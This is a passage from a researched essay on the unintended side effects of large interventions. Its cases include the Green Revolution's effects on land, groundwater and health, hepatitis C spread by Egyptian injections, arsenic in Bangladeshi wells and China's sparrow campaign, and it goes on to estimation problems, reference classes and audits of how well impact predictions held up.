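Borlaug argued that farmers who harvest more from each hectare need less land and can leave forests alone. The objection is that higher yields also make farming more profitable, which gives people a reason to clear more land.

In Gollin and colleagues' comparison, countries that gained more from the new varieties used less land for food crops than they otherwise would have. James Stevenson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with a computer model of world agriculture. They estimated that without the improved varieties, farmers would have needed 18 to 27 million more hectares of cropland in 2004 and would have cleared about 2 million hectares of forest for part of it. In 2025 Uris Baldos and colleagues estimated that the varieties had reduced cropland use by about 16 million hectares.

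These numbers are small, less than 2% of the world's cropland. Borlaug and others had claimed savings of hundreds of millions of hectares or more by calculating how much land today's harvest would need at the old yields. Those estimates were too high partly because, without the Green Revolution, food would have been more expensive and poor people would have eaten less and gone hungry. Higher prices would also have led other farmers to try harder to raise their yields.

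Whether higher yields spare land seems to depend on the place. In a country that consumes most of its own grain, extra grain lowers the local price and farmers stop ploughing poor fields. But a small region selling on the world market barely affects the price, so clearing more land is profitable. Thomas Hertel and colleagues found in 2014 that the Green Revolution in Asia and Latin America spared land worldwide, but that a future one in Africa might not for some decades, because African farmers have more unused land and now trade more. Studies of a single frontier region and of the whole world can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

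### Groundwater in north-west India

Rice needs a lot of water, and farmers in Punjab, a dry region, pump much of it from underground. The two satellites of the GRACE mission followed each other around the Earth, and scientists used small changes in the distance between them to measure the mass below, including water. Matthew Rodell and colleagues subtracted estimates of soil water from these measurements and reported in 2009 that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan had lost about 17.7 (± 4.5) cubic kilometres of groundwater a year between 2002 and 2008. Rainfall was close to normal, so drought did not cause the loss.

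In 2017, Akarsh Asoka and colleagues combined satellite data with well measurements and found that groundwater was falling in northern India and rising in the south. Changes in rainfall explained much of the variation in the south, but pumping for irrigation was the main cause in the north-west. In 2024, Vimal Mishra and colleagues estimated that northern India as a whole lost about 450 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2021.

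These measurements show how much water has been lost, but not how much of the loss was due to the seeds rather than the policies that came with them. The seeds contributed by making a second irrigated crop worth growing. But Punjab's government has also given farmers free electricity for their pumps for most of the time since 1997, and the national government buys rice at a guaranteed price. Reena Badiani-Magnusson and Katrina Jessoe compared districts over time and found that farmers pumped more groundwater when states subsidised their electricity more heavily.

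Millions of farmers in Bangladesh also pump groundwater to grow high-yielding rice in the dry season. Mohammad Shamsudduha and colleagues found in 2022 that in many places this pumping had made room underground for monsoon water that would otherwise have run off into the sea. Bangladesh gets far more rain than Punjab, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of free power, but it shows that the same seeds can be grown without emptying an aquifer. Punjab's loss is an effect of the means, and growing other crops or charging for electricity would have avoided much of it. The subsidies are partly a response effect, since farmers who had done well from wheat and rice became voters whom politicians were afraid to offend.

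In 2009 Punjab and Haryana tried to stop the loss of water by banning farmers from planting rice until the monsoon was near. As a side effect, the later harvest left farmers little time to clear their fields for wheat, so more of them burned the straw in November, when the air is still and the smoke lingers over Delhi.

### Chemicals, diets and chronic disease

Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon (2014) tested whether fertiliser in water harms babies. Indian farmers apply fertiliser when they plant, which is mainly in summer in some states and mainly in winter in others, so the researchers could compare children conceived in the same month in different states, and in different months in the same state. Infants were more likely to die if the water had contained more agricultural chemicals around the time of their conception. A 10% higher concentration was associated with roughly 5% more infant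 deaths, and the children of poor, uneducated rural women were affected most.

Brainerd and Menon isolate one harmful part of the Green Revolution, while the studies that found it saved infants measure its net effect, including better food and higher incomes. Both results can be true, and together they imply that the seeds would have saved even more children if farmers had kept the chemicals out of the water. Farmers often used too much nitrogen, partly because India's subsidies made it so cheap.

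Policy was even more clearly at fault in Indonesia, where the government paid most of the cost of insecticides for rice. Farmers sprayed so much that they killed the spiders that ate a pest called the brown planthopper, and the planthoppers became resistant and multiplied. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice and began to withdraw the subsidy. Farmers sprayed less and kept up their harvests.

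More food in childhood may also have harmed some people later. Sheetal Sekhri and Gauri Kartini Shastry compared Indians born before and after the new seeds arrived, in districts where groundwater made the seeds more useful and in districts where it made them less so. Von der Goltz and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people ate more calories and fat because of the Green Revolution and had worse health as adults. Again, this doesn't conflict with the findings on infant survival, because it concerns adult health. Chronic disease would be an effect of success if any plentiful supply of food caused it, and an effect of the means used if the cause was a diet dominated by wheat and rice.

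The Green Revolution's choice of crops narrowed the range that farmers grew. Borlaug acknowledged in 1970 that harvests of pulses, such as lentils and chickpeas, had not increased, although people who lived on cereals needed them. Guaranteed prices for wheat and rice then made other crops less attractive. Kyle Davis and colleagues calculated in 2018 that Indian farmers could use a third less irrigation water and grow food containing about a quarter more iron if they replaced rice with maize, millet or sorghum wherever one of these suited the district better.

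One nutritional harm probably came from the seeds themselves. Scientists at Rothamsted, an English research station, have grown wheat on the same field since 1843 and stored samples of the grain. Ming-Sheng Fan and colleagues found in 2008 that the grain's zinc, iron, copper and magnesium content had been stable until the mid-1960s and then fell when the station switched to short varieties. The soil contained as much of these minerals as before. Subsidies could not explain this decline, though breeders can select for mineral content if they are given that goal.

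### What Wharton and Borlaug expected

Two early documents can be used to test whether people foresaw the Green Revolution's side effects. The first is "The Green Revolution: Cornucopia or Pandora's Box?", which the economist Clifton Wharton published in Foreign Affairs in 1969, two or three years after the new harvests began. Wharton thought the change had arrived so suddenly that it had "caught many unawares", as TIME's *Seeds of Revolution* quotes him, and he called for long-range planning. The second is Borlaug's Nobel lecture, given the following year.

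| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and markets will not cope with the larger harvests | Wharton | Borne out almost at once |
| Rice exporters will lose customers as importers grow their own | Wharton | Borne out briefly, then wrong; Thailand became the largest exporter |
| Richer farmers will gain first and poorer ones may lose | Wharton | Partly borne out |
| Pests and diseases may sweep through uniform crops | Both | Borne out, but without famine |
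| The new methods can provide enough food for three decades | Borlaug | Borne out for total production |
| Many hungry people will still be too poor to buy the food | Borlaug | Borne out |
| Improved sorghum and millet are ready for similar campaigns | Borlaug | Mostly wrong; they came later and gained less |
| World population will reach 6.5 billion in 2000 at current growth | Borlaug | Too high; it was about 6.1 billion |
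| People will curb population growth within two decades | Borlaug | Partly borne out; growth slowed, but gradually |

Storage was already a problem. In West Pakistan, rats, insects, thieves and smugglers took up to 20% of the crop, TIME reported, and in 1968 officials in northern India closed village schools for two months to store wheat in them, while people elsewhere in the country starved. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *It's a Revolution All Right* reports that in 1969 planners at the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) also expected poverty to become the main obstacle, because masses of unemployed people would have no money for food.

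Wharton's prediction about inequality is the hardest to judge. Donald Freebairn's 1995 review of more than 300 studies found that about 80% of those with a conclusion reported growing inequality. But Western writers and broad essays usually reported this, while Asian researchers who studied particular places in India or the Philippines often did not. Poorer households gained more in infant survival, as noted above, so the gap in infant deaths probably narrowed even if the income gap widened. Some warnings were much too pessimistic. The head of the FAO said in 1970 that a badly managed Green Revolution could cause "a conflagration of violence that would sweep through millions of lives", according to TIME. There were deadly clashes over land and wages, but nothing on that scale.

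Borlaug missed two things that now look important. He feared that population growth would cancel the gain in food, but did not suggest that the gain might lower the birth rate. He also reported with satisfaction that Indian farmers had sunk 70,000 private wells in one season, but did not mention that the water might run out. The second omission is more understandable because leaking canals had waterlogged many fields in the region, and wells helped to drain them.

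M. S. Swaminathan, the geneticist who led the wheat programme on the Indian side, told the Indian Science Congress in January 1968 that careless pumping would rapidly exhaust the country's groundwater. In the same speech he warned that pesticide residues could cause disease and that pests would spread if farmers planted one or two varieties everywhere. Judging by dated documents, people in the programme foresaw most of its environmental harm before most of the wells existed, but India continued to subsidise the pumps.

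### Effects that reach every region

Like the regional studies of malaria, most of these comparisons miss effects that are the same everywhere. They can also count a loss in one place as a gain in another. Suppose new wheat raises incomes by 20% in wheat districts and by 5% in millet districts, where people can now buy cheaper food. The comparison gives an effect of 15%, which leaves out the gain in the millet districts. If millet growers instead lose 5% because cheap wheat drives down the price of their crop, the comparison gives 25%, because their loss is added to the wheat districts' gain.

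How much a study leaves out depends on what the researchers compare. Von der Goltz and colleagues exclude effects shared by a whole country, including any nationwide fall in food prices. Gollin and colleagues include national effects but omit effects that work through world prices and trade. Neither method could detect the warming from nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil releases, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere and affects countries whether or not they grow the new wheat.

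The data also end too early to show some harms, in 2000 for the infant study and in 2010 for the income study. A district that is draining its aquifer has excellent harvests until the pumps run dry, and until then the statistics include the harvests but not the lost groundwater. Meha Jain and colleagues estimated in 2021 that if Indian farmers lost the groundwater in overused areas and could not replace it, they would have to give up as much as 20% of the country's winter cropland, and 68% in the worst-affected areas.

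## Other interventions, and how often serious side effects occur

Smallpox eradication, the DDT campaigns and the Green Revolution all had side effects, but as far as anyone can measure, each did far more good than harm. Some other campaigns that met their immediate aim turned out worse. Egyptian health workers spread hepatitis C while treating schistosomiasis, villagers in Bangladesh switched to well water that had fewer germs but often contained arsenic, and China's campaign to kill sparrows came shortly before a famine.

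### Injections in Egypt

Schistosomiasis is caused by parasitic worms that spend part of their lives in freshwater snails and enter people through the skin. It became more common in Egypt after engineers dammed the Nile and farmers began to irrigate all year, because the snails live in irrigation canals. Health workers treated it with injections from the 1920s to the 1980s, and from the 1950s the health ministry ran mass campaigns with the drug tartar emetic. The ministry did this on WHO's advice, according to *Hepatitis C in Egypt* (Elgharably, Gomaa and colleagues, 2016).

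Patients needed a course of injections. *Prevalence and Modes of Transmission of Hepatitis C Virus Infection* (2024) reports more than 2 million injections a year for about 250,000 patients between 1964 and 1982, or at least eight per patient. Staff reused the syringes, often after boiling them for less than two minutes. If one patient carried hepatitis C, a blood-borne virus that can destroy the liver over decades, the next could catch it.

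Egypt ended up with possibly the highest rate of hepatitis C in the world. *The role of parenteral antischistosomal therapy in the spread of hepatitis C* (2000), by Christina Frank, Thomas Strickland and colleagues, compared each generation's exposure to the injections, estimated from ministry records, with the share of that generation who had antibodies to the virus. The study covered almost 8,500 people, and those who had received the most injections were the most likely to be infected, according to Science News' *Treating one disease caused another*. Strickland told the magazine that the programme caused the country's high infection rate.

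Later research suggests that this claim was too strong. In *Characterizing the historical role of parenteral antischistosomal therapy in hepatitis C virus* (2020), Ayoub, Chemaitelly and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the Egyptian population to two national surveys and 259 other measurements of infection. They attribute about 964,000 infections (uncertainty interval 823,000 to 1,129,000) to the injections, or 6% of the 16.4 million infections since 1950. Even at the peak in 1965, the injections caused only about a fifth of new infections. Ayoub and colleagues mainly blame the rapid expansion of health care in general, at a time when many clinics sterilised their equipment badly.

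But the 6% includes only people who caught the virus directly from the injections. Someone infected in 1965 could pass the virus to others through a dentist's instruments for decades afterwards, and the model counts those later infections under other causes. Without the campaigns, the epidemic would presumably have been more than 6% smaller. *The epidemiology and iatrogenic transmission of hepatitis C virus in Egypt* (Pybus, Drummond and colleagues, 2003) used genetic differences between virus samples to reconstruct the epidemic's early growth, and found that infections grew exponentially between 1930 and 1955. This suggests that injections may have started the epidemic even if they directly caused few of the later cases. However, *Female Genital Cutting and Hepatitis C Spread in Egypt* points out that several other countries ran similar campaigns with unsterile needles and had no such epidemic.

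British doctors reported in the 1940s, before the largest campaigns, that shared syringes spread jaundice among patients at syphilis clinics. Health authorities thought their methods of disinfection were good enough. Nobody could have warned about hepatitis C specifically, because scientists identified the virus only in 1989. The infections came from injecting the treatment, and in the 1980s doctors switched to praziquantel, a drug that patients swallow.

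### Wells in Bangladesh

Villagers in Bangladesh once drank mainly from ponds and rivers, which spread cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases. From the 1970s, UNICEF, the government and then villagers themselves sank millions of tube wells, narrow pipes with a hand pump on top. Most draw groundwater from less than 140 feet down. *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* (2026) credits the wells with part of the large fall in diarrhoea among young children. But in much of the country, the sediment at that depth contains arsenic, and some of it dissolves in the water. People can't taste the arsenic, and it takes years to cause cancer or heart disease.

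One of the largest studies of the resulting deaths followed about 116,000 people over the age of 15. The European Food Safety Authority's *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food* lists its results. Researchers compared people whose well water contained less than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the limit WHO recommends, with people who drank more:

| Arsenic in well water (micrograms per litre) | Extra deaths, excluding accidents | 95% confidence interval |
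|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 16% | 6–26% |
| 50–149 | 26% | 18–36% |
| 150–299 | 36% | 27–47% |
| 300 or more | 35% | 23–48% |

The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and wealth. Neighbouring wells can differ greatly in arsenic for geological reasons, and families didn't know about the arsenic when they chose where to dig, so the comparison is more convincing than most of its kind. In 2012 Sara Flanagan and colleagues estimated that arsenic caused about 43,000 deaths a year in Bangladesh.

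The government and aid agencies tested the wells and told people to stop drinking from those with too much arsenic. In a 2011 working paper, Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam found that before the testing, children died at similar rates in households with and without arsenic in their wells. Afterwards, infant and child deaths were 27% higher in the households with arsenic, which had a reason to switch. Some had gone back to ponds, or now carried water home from a distant well and stored it, which gave germs time to grow. Even a neighbour's low-arsenic well could be a problem. *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh* explains that shallow wells with little arsenic may contain more faecal bacteria, because water runs down to them quickly and the soil filters it less.

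Adults who switched seem to have benefited. *Genetic variation in the FMO and GSTO gene clusters impacts arsenic metabolism* describes a study that has followed more than 20,000 adults in one district since 2000. In 2025 Fen Wu and colleagues reported that, among nearly 11,000 of them, people whose arsenic levels had fallen from high to low were up to 50% less likely to die of chronic disease than people whose levels had stayed high. This is an association, and people who manage to find cleaner water may be healthier in other ways. Both findings can be true, since the people killed by germs are mainly small children, while arsenic mainly kills adults. Unless a family had another source of clean water, advice to stop using a well therefore helped some members and endangered others.

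No one is known to have predicted the poisoning in writing before the drilling began. But doctors in Taiwan had linked arsenic in wells to skin cancer by 1968, and in 1983 a doctor in West Bengal, just across the border, diagnosed arsenic poisoning in villagers who drank from tube wells. In 1992 the British Geological Survey published tests of Bangladeshi groundwater for many other elements, but not for arsenic. Officials confirmed the problem in Bangladesh only in 1993. A simple arsenic test would have revealed this side effect of the wells before most of them were drilled.

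### Sparrows in China

In 1958 the Chinese government mobilised the country to kill flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. Mao Zedong had added sparrows because farmers complained that the birds ate grain. People smashed nests and eggs, and banged pots to keep the birds flying until they died of exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. But sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70–80% of their chicks' diet. After the campaign, locusts and other insects attacked the crops.

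The Chinese biologist Zhu Xi had warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to bring the birds back. Mao went ahead anyway, and did not replace sparrows with bedbugs on the list until 1960. Scientists had anticipated the second-order effects and Mao ignored their advice, so it is not quite accurate to attribute the catastrophe to a failure to anticipate them, as the economics website VoxDev does.

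In the working paper *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank (a different Frank), Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the damage. Nobody had counted the sparrows before the campaign, so the researchers used modern sightings, climate and soil to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They then compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after 1958. They took the harvest figures from local histories of 610 rural counties, because officials at the time had exaggerated their harvests.

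Before 1958, rice harvests had followed similar trends in both kinds of county, and wheat had done slightly better, if anything, where sparrows were likely to be common. From 1958 to 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an additional 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in these counties, partly because farmers planted more of them. The researchers attribute about 20% of the crop losses during the Great Famine of 1959–61 to the killing of sparrows.

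The government's grain quotas contributed to the deaths, along with the lost grain. The government expected larger harvests without sparrows, and it took more grain from the counties where the harvest had fallen most. In 1960, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, about a tenth of the average death rate that year. Frank and colleagues estimate that the campaign caused about 1.95 million deaths, 6.5% of all deaths in the famine years, but they doubt it could have caused that many without the quotas.

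The estimate for deaths is much less certain than the one for harvests. When the researchers average over 1958–61 and use the full suitability score, the estimated effect on deaths is smaller than its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect is clearer when they divide the counties into two halves. The more suitable half had 5.1 more deaths per 1,000 people a year, with a standard error of 2.2. Other policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of forced industrialisation and collective farming, also affected these counties in the same years. The researchers tested several of them and still found the effect, but the figure of nearly two million deaths is rough.

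The government killed sparrows to have more grain, so the insects were an effect of the means it chose. The campaign achieved only its immediate aim of killing sparrows, and it is the one case here that clearly did more harm than good.

### Two counts that start from a list

People remember these campaigns because of the harm they caused, so researchers can't use them to estimate how often such harm occurs. That estimate requires a list of interventions compiled without regard to how they turned out, and biologists have two such lists.

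The first is a list of insects and other organisms released to eat foreign weeds. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, counted 512 of these organisms up to May 2012 and searched for reports of damage to other plants. They rated the damage on a five-step scale from minimal to massive, and counted it as significant only if it affected a whole plant population, for example by reducing its reproduction. If an insect chewed some leaves of a native plant and the plant recovered, the damage was not counted as significant.

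Suckling and Sforza found no recorded damage from 469 agents, minor or minimal damage from 39, and significant damage from four, or 0.8%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. All four agents attacked thistles or cacti closely related to the weeds they were meant to eat. The worst was a moth released against cacti in the Caribbean. It later reached Florida, where it threatens one of the rarest cacti in North America. Suckling and Sforza consider the damage predictable and say that regulators would not permit the releases today. In the 1960s, officials worried mostly about whether an insect would eat crops, and less about wild thistles.

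Most programmes did little to monitor what happened after a release. Suckling and Sforza think that somebody would usually have noticed if a plant population had collapsed, which is plausible for a cactus but less so for an obscure herb. They also found it hard to count indirect effects. In one case, a weevil ate the seeds of native thistles, and the native flies that depended on those seeds declined. Sforza works at a biological-control laboratory, and the paper partly defends the method against critics who repeatedly cite the same few disasters. The count may still be right, but another team might have set a lower threshold for significant damage.

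The second list covers islands where conservationists have removed rats, goats, cats and other non-native mammals. For *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains* (2016), Jones, Holmes and colleagues searched the literature and interviewed experts about successful removals in eight countries. They found that 236 native animal species had benefited from 251 removals on 181 islands, while seven had been harmed on six islands.

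Jones and colleagues counted a loss only if a population shrank and had not recovered when biologists last checked, 3 to 17 years after the removal. They left out deaths that did not reduce a population for long. For instance, 320 gulls died on Hawadax Island in Alaska after eating poisoned bait or dead rats, but within a year there were at least ten times as many gulls as before. The researchers expect four of the eight populations they counted as losses to recover fully.

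The comparison of 236 with seven is still too favourable. People had deliberately established or added to about 40% of the populations that gained, so removing the mammals was not the only cause of those gains. The count also excludes plants, which can suffer if the removed animal had been keeping another foreign animal in check. After rangers removed the last cats from Australia's Macquarie Island in 2000, rabbits multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation, although biologists disagree about how much the loss of the cats contributed. Only 22 studies described how particular species had responded. Conservationists have now completed more than 1,500 removals, but *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* (2025) notes that they still rarely monitor anything except whether the mammals are gone.

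### Choosing what to count

Suppose a government wants to release genetically altered mosquitoes to end malaria and needs to estimate the risk. It could look at past malaria campaigns, deliberate releases of organisms, attempts to remove a species, or disease eradications. Each set gives a different estimate, and the records don't show which set to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

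In "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that defining probability differently, for example as a reasonable person's degree of belief instead of a frequency, doesn't avoid the problem, because some version of it arises for every major theory of probability that can guide our expectations. He concluded that probabilities are always relative to something. There is a probability of harm given that the intervention releases an organism, and another given that it is a malaria campaign, but no single probability of harm apart from such descriptions. This removes the contradiction between the different answers, but the government still needs a way to choose which one to act on.

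Narrower classes contain cases that are more like the new one, but fewer of them. The class of eradicated human diseases has only one member, smallpox. The list of weed-control agents has 512, but releasing a beetle in one valley is a much smaller intervention than ending a disease everywhere. Interventions that change the whole world are too rare for anyone to compile a long list of them.

The definition of serious harm matters just as much. Under the standard used for weeds, the decline of one native plant population is significant, and every large campaign described so far would probably count as harmful. If serious harm means that the intervention did more harm than good, only the sparrow campaign clearly qualifies. Depending on the definition, it can therefore be correct to say that serious side effects nearly always follow a large intervention or that they seldom do.

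Historians also write more about memorable harms, which makes harm look more common than it is. If ten of 1,000 campaigns end in disaster, and historians write about eight of those ten but only 12 of the others, 40% of the campaigns they cover are disasters, although the true rate is 1%. A single species, the thistle weevil, accounted for half of the non-target damage that biologists had recorded before Suckling and Sforza's review.

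Other errors make interventions look safer than they are. In 1985 nobody could test for the virus behind the hepatitis C epidemic, and nobody had found arsenic in Bangladesh's wells, so even a careful researcher would have counted both campaigns as successes without serious side effects. If biologists notice only one in four cases of significant damage from weed-control agents, the true number is 16 instead of four, or about 3% of the releases.

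Leaving out failures, as the comparison with a successful AI requires, also changes the rate. Many weed-control agents die out or have little effect, and an insect that dies out cannot do much damage. In New Zealand, only 24% of agents clearly reduced their weed. If the same is true worldwide, about 123 of the 512 agents succeeded. If four of those were harmful, the rate of harm would be 3%, and if 16 were, it would be 13%. Together, these assumptions raise the estimate from 0.8% to 13% without any new observations of damage, and nobody knows whether they are right.

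In other cases, excluding failures hides harm. In 1935 the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, a government research body in Queensland, Australia, imported cane toads to eat beetles in sugar cane. The toads ignored most of the beetles, so the project doesn't count as a success, and a rate of serious side effects based on successes leaves out the native predators the toads poisoned. A campaign may also be excluded because its leaders notice harm early and stop before reaching their aim. Someone deciding whether to start doesn't yet know whether the plan will work, so a rate calculated only from successes is the wrong one for them to use.

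### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman gave another reason to distrust stories about side effects. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he described three arguments that opponents of reform had used for two centuries, against the French Revolution, votes for ordinary people and the welfare state. He called the first the perversity thesis. It claims that an attempt to improve something will make that very thing worse, as when critics of poor relief say that it produces more poor people. (The other two claim that a reform will achieve nothing, or that it will endanger something more valuable.)

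Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes occur, but he objected that people assume them too easily. An unwanted effect usually cancels only part of the benefit, and governments can learn from it and adjust the policy. Unintended effects can also be welcome. He mentioned that compulsory schooling made it easier for many mothers to take jobs. A writer who collects only perverse cases will find plenty, and the argument that policies backfire sounds clever because it makes well-meaning people look foolish.

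The cases here mostly support Hirschman. DDT did not increase malaria, and the Green Revolution did not cause hunger. According to Gollin and colleagues, the Green Revolution even slowed population growth, which many people had feared it would speed up. The injections in Egypt spread hepatitis C, but they also treated schistosomiasis. Only the sparrow campaign was perverse in his strict sense, since a policy meant to increase the grain harvest reduced it.

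But the objection is about how people argue, and a stock argument can be correct. Zhu Xi's warning about sparrows had the form that Hirschman distrusted, yet Mao would have done better to ask what sparrows eat than whether scientists often make such objections. Hirschman's point is a good reason to demand a mechanism and some evidence before accepting a claim of perverse effects, but not a reason to assume that a particular plan is safe.

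### A class with no catastrophe

Suppose that someone settles on a class and finds no catastrophe in it. The rate could still be above zero, because rare events often fail to appear in a short list. If each case has a probability p of ending in catastrophe and the cases are independent, the probability that all n cases go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

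p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 cases, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.86, so the bound is about 14%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing 20 cases without a catastrophe would be less than 5%. For long lists, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

| Independent cases without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

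The last row is close to a real result. According to Suckling and Sforza, no agent on their list did more than minimal damage to crops. If the records are complete and the releases were independent, the rate of serious crop damage is probably below 0.6%. For campaigns on the scale of smallpox eradication, even 20 comparable cases would be hard to find, and the result again depends on the choice of reference class. If the sparrow campaign is one of the 20 and counts as a catastrophe, the upper bound on the rate of catastrophe rises from 14% to about 22%.

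These bounds are too low if the cases depend on one another. Suppose that 25 agencies each release 20 insects, and that each agency uses its own safety test. If each test either catches every dangerous insect or misses them all, there are only 25 independent trials, and the bound for 500 releases without a serious side effect is 11%, not 0.6%. Real releases fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Most took place in five countries, whose scientists read the same research and for decades tested the risk to crops more carefully than the risk to wild plants. The DDT campaigns were also closely connected, since dozens of countries followed one WHO plan with the same insecticide.

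The bound also doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe would be. If 500 interventions each saved 10,000 lives and none caused a catastrophe, the record would still be compatible with a 0.6% risk per intervention. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that risk means an expected 60,000 deaths per intervention, six times the number of lives saved. A single catastrophe would kill twice as many people as all 500 interventions had saved. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone able to study the record would find no such catastrophe in it, whether the risk had been high or low.

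## Tests of how well people and AI models predict an intervention's effects

A rate calculated from past interventions shows how often something went badly wrong, but not what will go wrong next time. That requires a specific prediction, like the Global Commission's about monkeypox or Wharton's about the Green Revolution. But those are two well-known cases, and nobody kept a list of everything people predicted at the time. A fairer test would be to record all the predictions first and check them later.

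### Audits of environmental impact statements

In many countries, a developer who wants to build a mine or a motorway must first publish an environmental impact statement, which predicts how the project will affect its surroundings. Some years later, an auditor can compare the predictions with what happened.

Buckley's *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991) compared predicted impacts with actual ones across the country. Australian developers had produced up to 1,000 environmental impact statements between 1974 and 1982, and Buckley found adequate monitoring data for only about 3% of them. The numerical predictions he could test were 44% accurate on average. He measured accuracy as a ratio of the predicted and actual impacts, with the smaller divided by the larger. If a mine was expected to release 100 tonnes of dust, the prediction is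 50% accurate whether the mine released 200 tonnes or 50. An average of 44% therefore means that predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about two. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that the predictions were less than 50% accurate, which could be misread as meaning that most were simply wrong.

Predictions averaged 33% accuracy where the impact was worse than predicted and 53% where it was the same or milder. A regulator who wanted a safety margin would have needed to allow for impacts about three times as large as predicted, and sometimes larger.

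*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British study, used a looser test and got a better result. It examined 865 predictions about 28 projects and could check 488 of them (56%). It judged 383 of those (78%) accurate or nearly accurate. Across all 865 predictions, the share that were right could be anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on the 377 that could not be checked. In an earlier British audit, published in 1984, Ron Bisset could test only 77 of 791 predictions about four developments, and 57 of those 77 were probably accurate.

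A prediction can be untestable because it is vague ("no significant effect on the landscape"), because the developer changed the plans or because nobody took measurements. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ahammed 2007) describes monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest parts of the process worldwide. The predictions that auditors can check are mostly about things that somebody already had a reason to measure, such as noise, so they may well be easier to get right than the rest. A public prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, which is a version of Merton's problem. If an impact statement predicts that dust will reach a village, the developer may respond by watering the roads, and the prediction will then look wrong.

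All these audits start from the predictions in the statement, so a statement with five correct predictions about noise would score 100% even if it never mentioned that the mine would poison a river.

### Alarms that may have been false

Predicting a harm that never happens is also a mistake, and it can be expensive. Hansen and Tickner reviewed such mistakes for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious hazard before the evidence is conclusive. Its critics say it leads governments to regulate minor or imaginary risks.

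Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, and accepted only four. One was the American government's vaccination of more than 40 million people in 1976 against an epidemic of swine flu that never came. The others were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on treating food with radiation, and measures against a maize disease, southern corn leaf blight. They put most of the other cases into one of these groups:

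- The risk was real after all.
- Scientists have not yet settled whether it is real.
- There was an alarm, but no government regulated the hazard.
- The action against one risk created another, so the dispute is really about which was worse.

The classification is reasonable for measuring how often governments regulate things that turn out to be harmless, but it works less well as a test of prediction. It doesn't count a wrong forecast as a false alarm if no government acted on it. It also excludes unsettled cases, some of which may turn out to be harmless. Four is therefore the minimum number of false alarms, and it can't be turned into a rate because the 88 cases come from critics' complaints, not from a list of all warnings.

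The reviewers' judgement matters a good deal in the remaining cases, and the publisher has taken a side on precaution. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, says that "vested interests" have strongly opposed precaution, and criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. The classification may still be right, but it would be more convincing if a panel that included some critics of precaution had sorted the same 88 cases without knowing the first result.

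### Governing a simulated country

Audits are limited to what somebody happened to measure. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner avoided this limit by having volunteers govern an imaginary place simulated on a computer, which recorded everything.

In one of his simulations, twelve volunteers had dictatorial power over Tanaland, a region in East Africa with farming villages and nomadic herders. Their job was to make the inhabitants better off. They had six sessions, spread over ten simulated years, in which they could, for example, irrigate fields, bring in doctors or change the hunting rules.

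A typical run began well. The player improved farming and medical care, fewer people died, and there was more to eat. The player then thought that the main problem was solved. But the population was now growing exponentially, while the harvest grew by about the same amount each year. After roughly seven years the population overtook the food supply and there was a famine that the player could no longer stop. Players who had rats and monkeys killed to protect the crops had another surprise, since insects that those animals used to eat multiplied. (Mao's government made much the same mistake with real sparrows.)

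*The Logic of Failure* (Dörner, 1990) describes a similar simulation about the Moros, a tribe of semi-nomads in the Sahel. Players can't directly observe some important variables, including the groundwater level. A player who drills wells and sees the herds grow may not notice that the water is running out. The simulation was difficult, but some players governed the Moros well.

In Dörner's largest experiment, 48 volunteers each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town whose main employer was a town-owned watch factory. The better mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and checked whether their earlier decisions had worked. The weaker ones jumped between topics or spent their time on something small that they understood. Intelligence test scores predicted performance poorly, but Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) reopened that question in *Impact of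 Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* and called for more realistic simulations.

These are only correlations, and a player who is doing well has more time to think. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* describes a later experiment that is better evidence that thinking helps. Güss and colleagues interrupted people fighting a simulated forest fire and asked what they understood about the game, what they didn't, and what they would do differently. These players then did better than players who had no break or who spent it on an unrelated task. Explaining how the system works seems to help less. In several experiments, players could repeat what the researchers had told them about the links between variables but didn't control the system any better.

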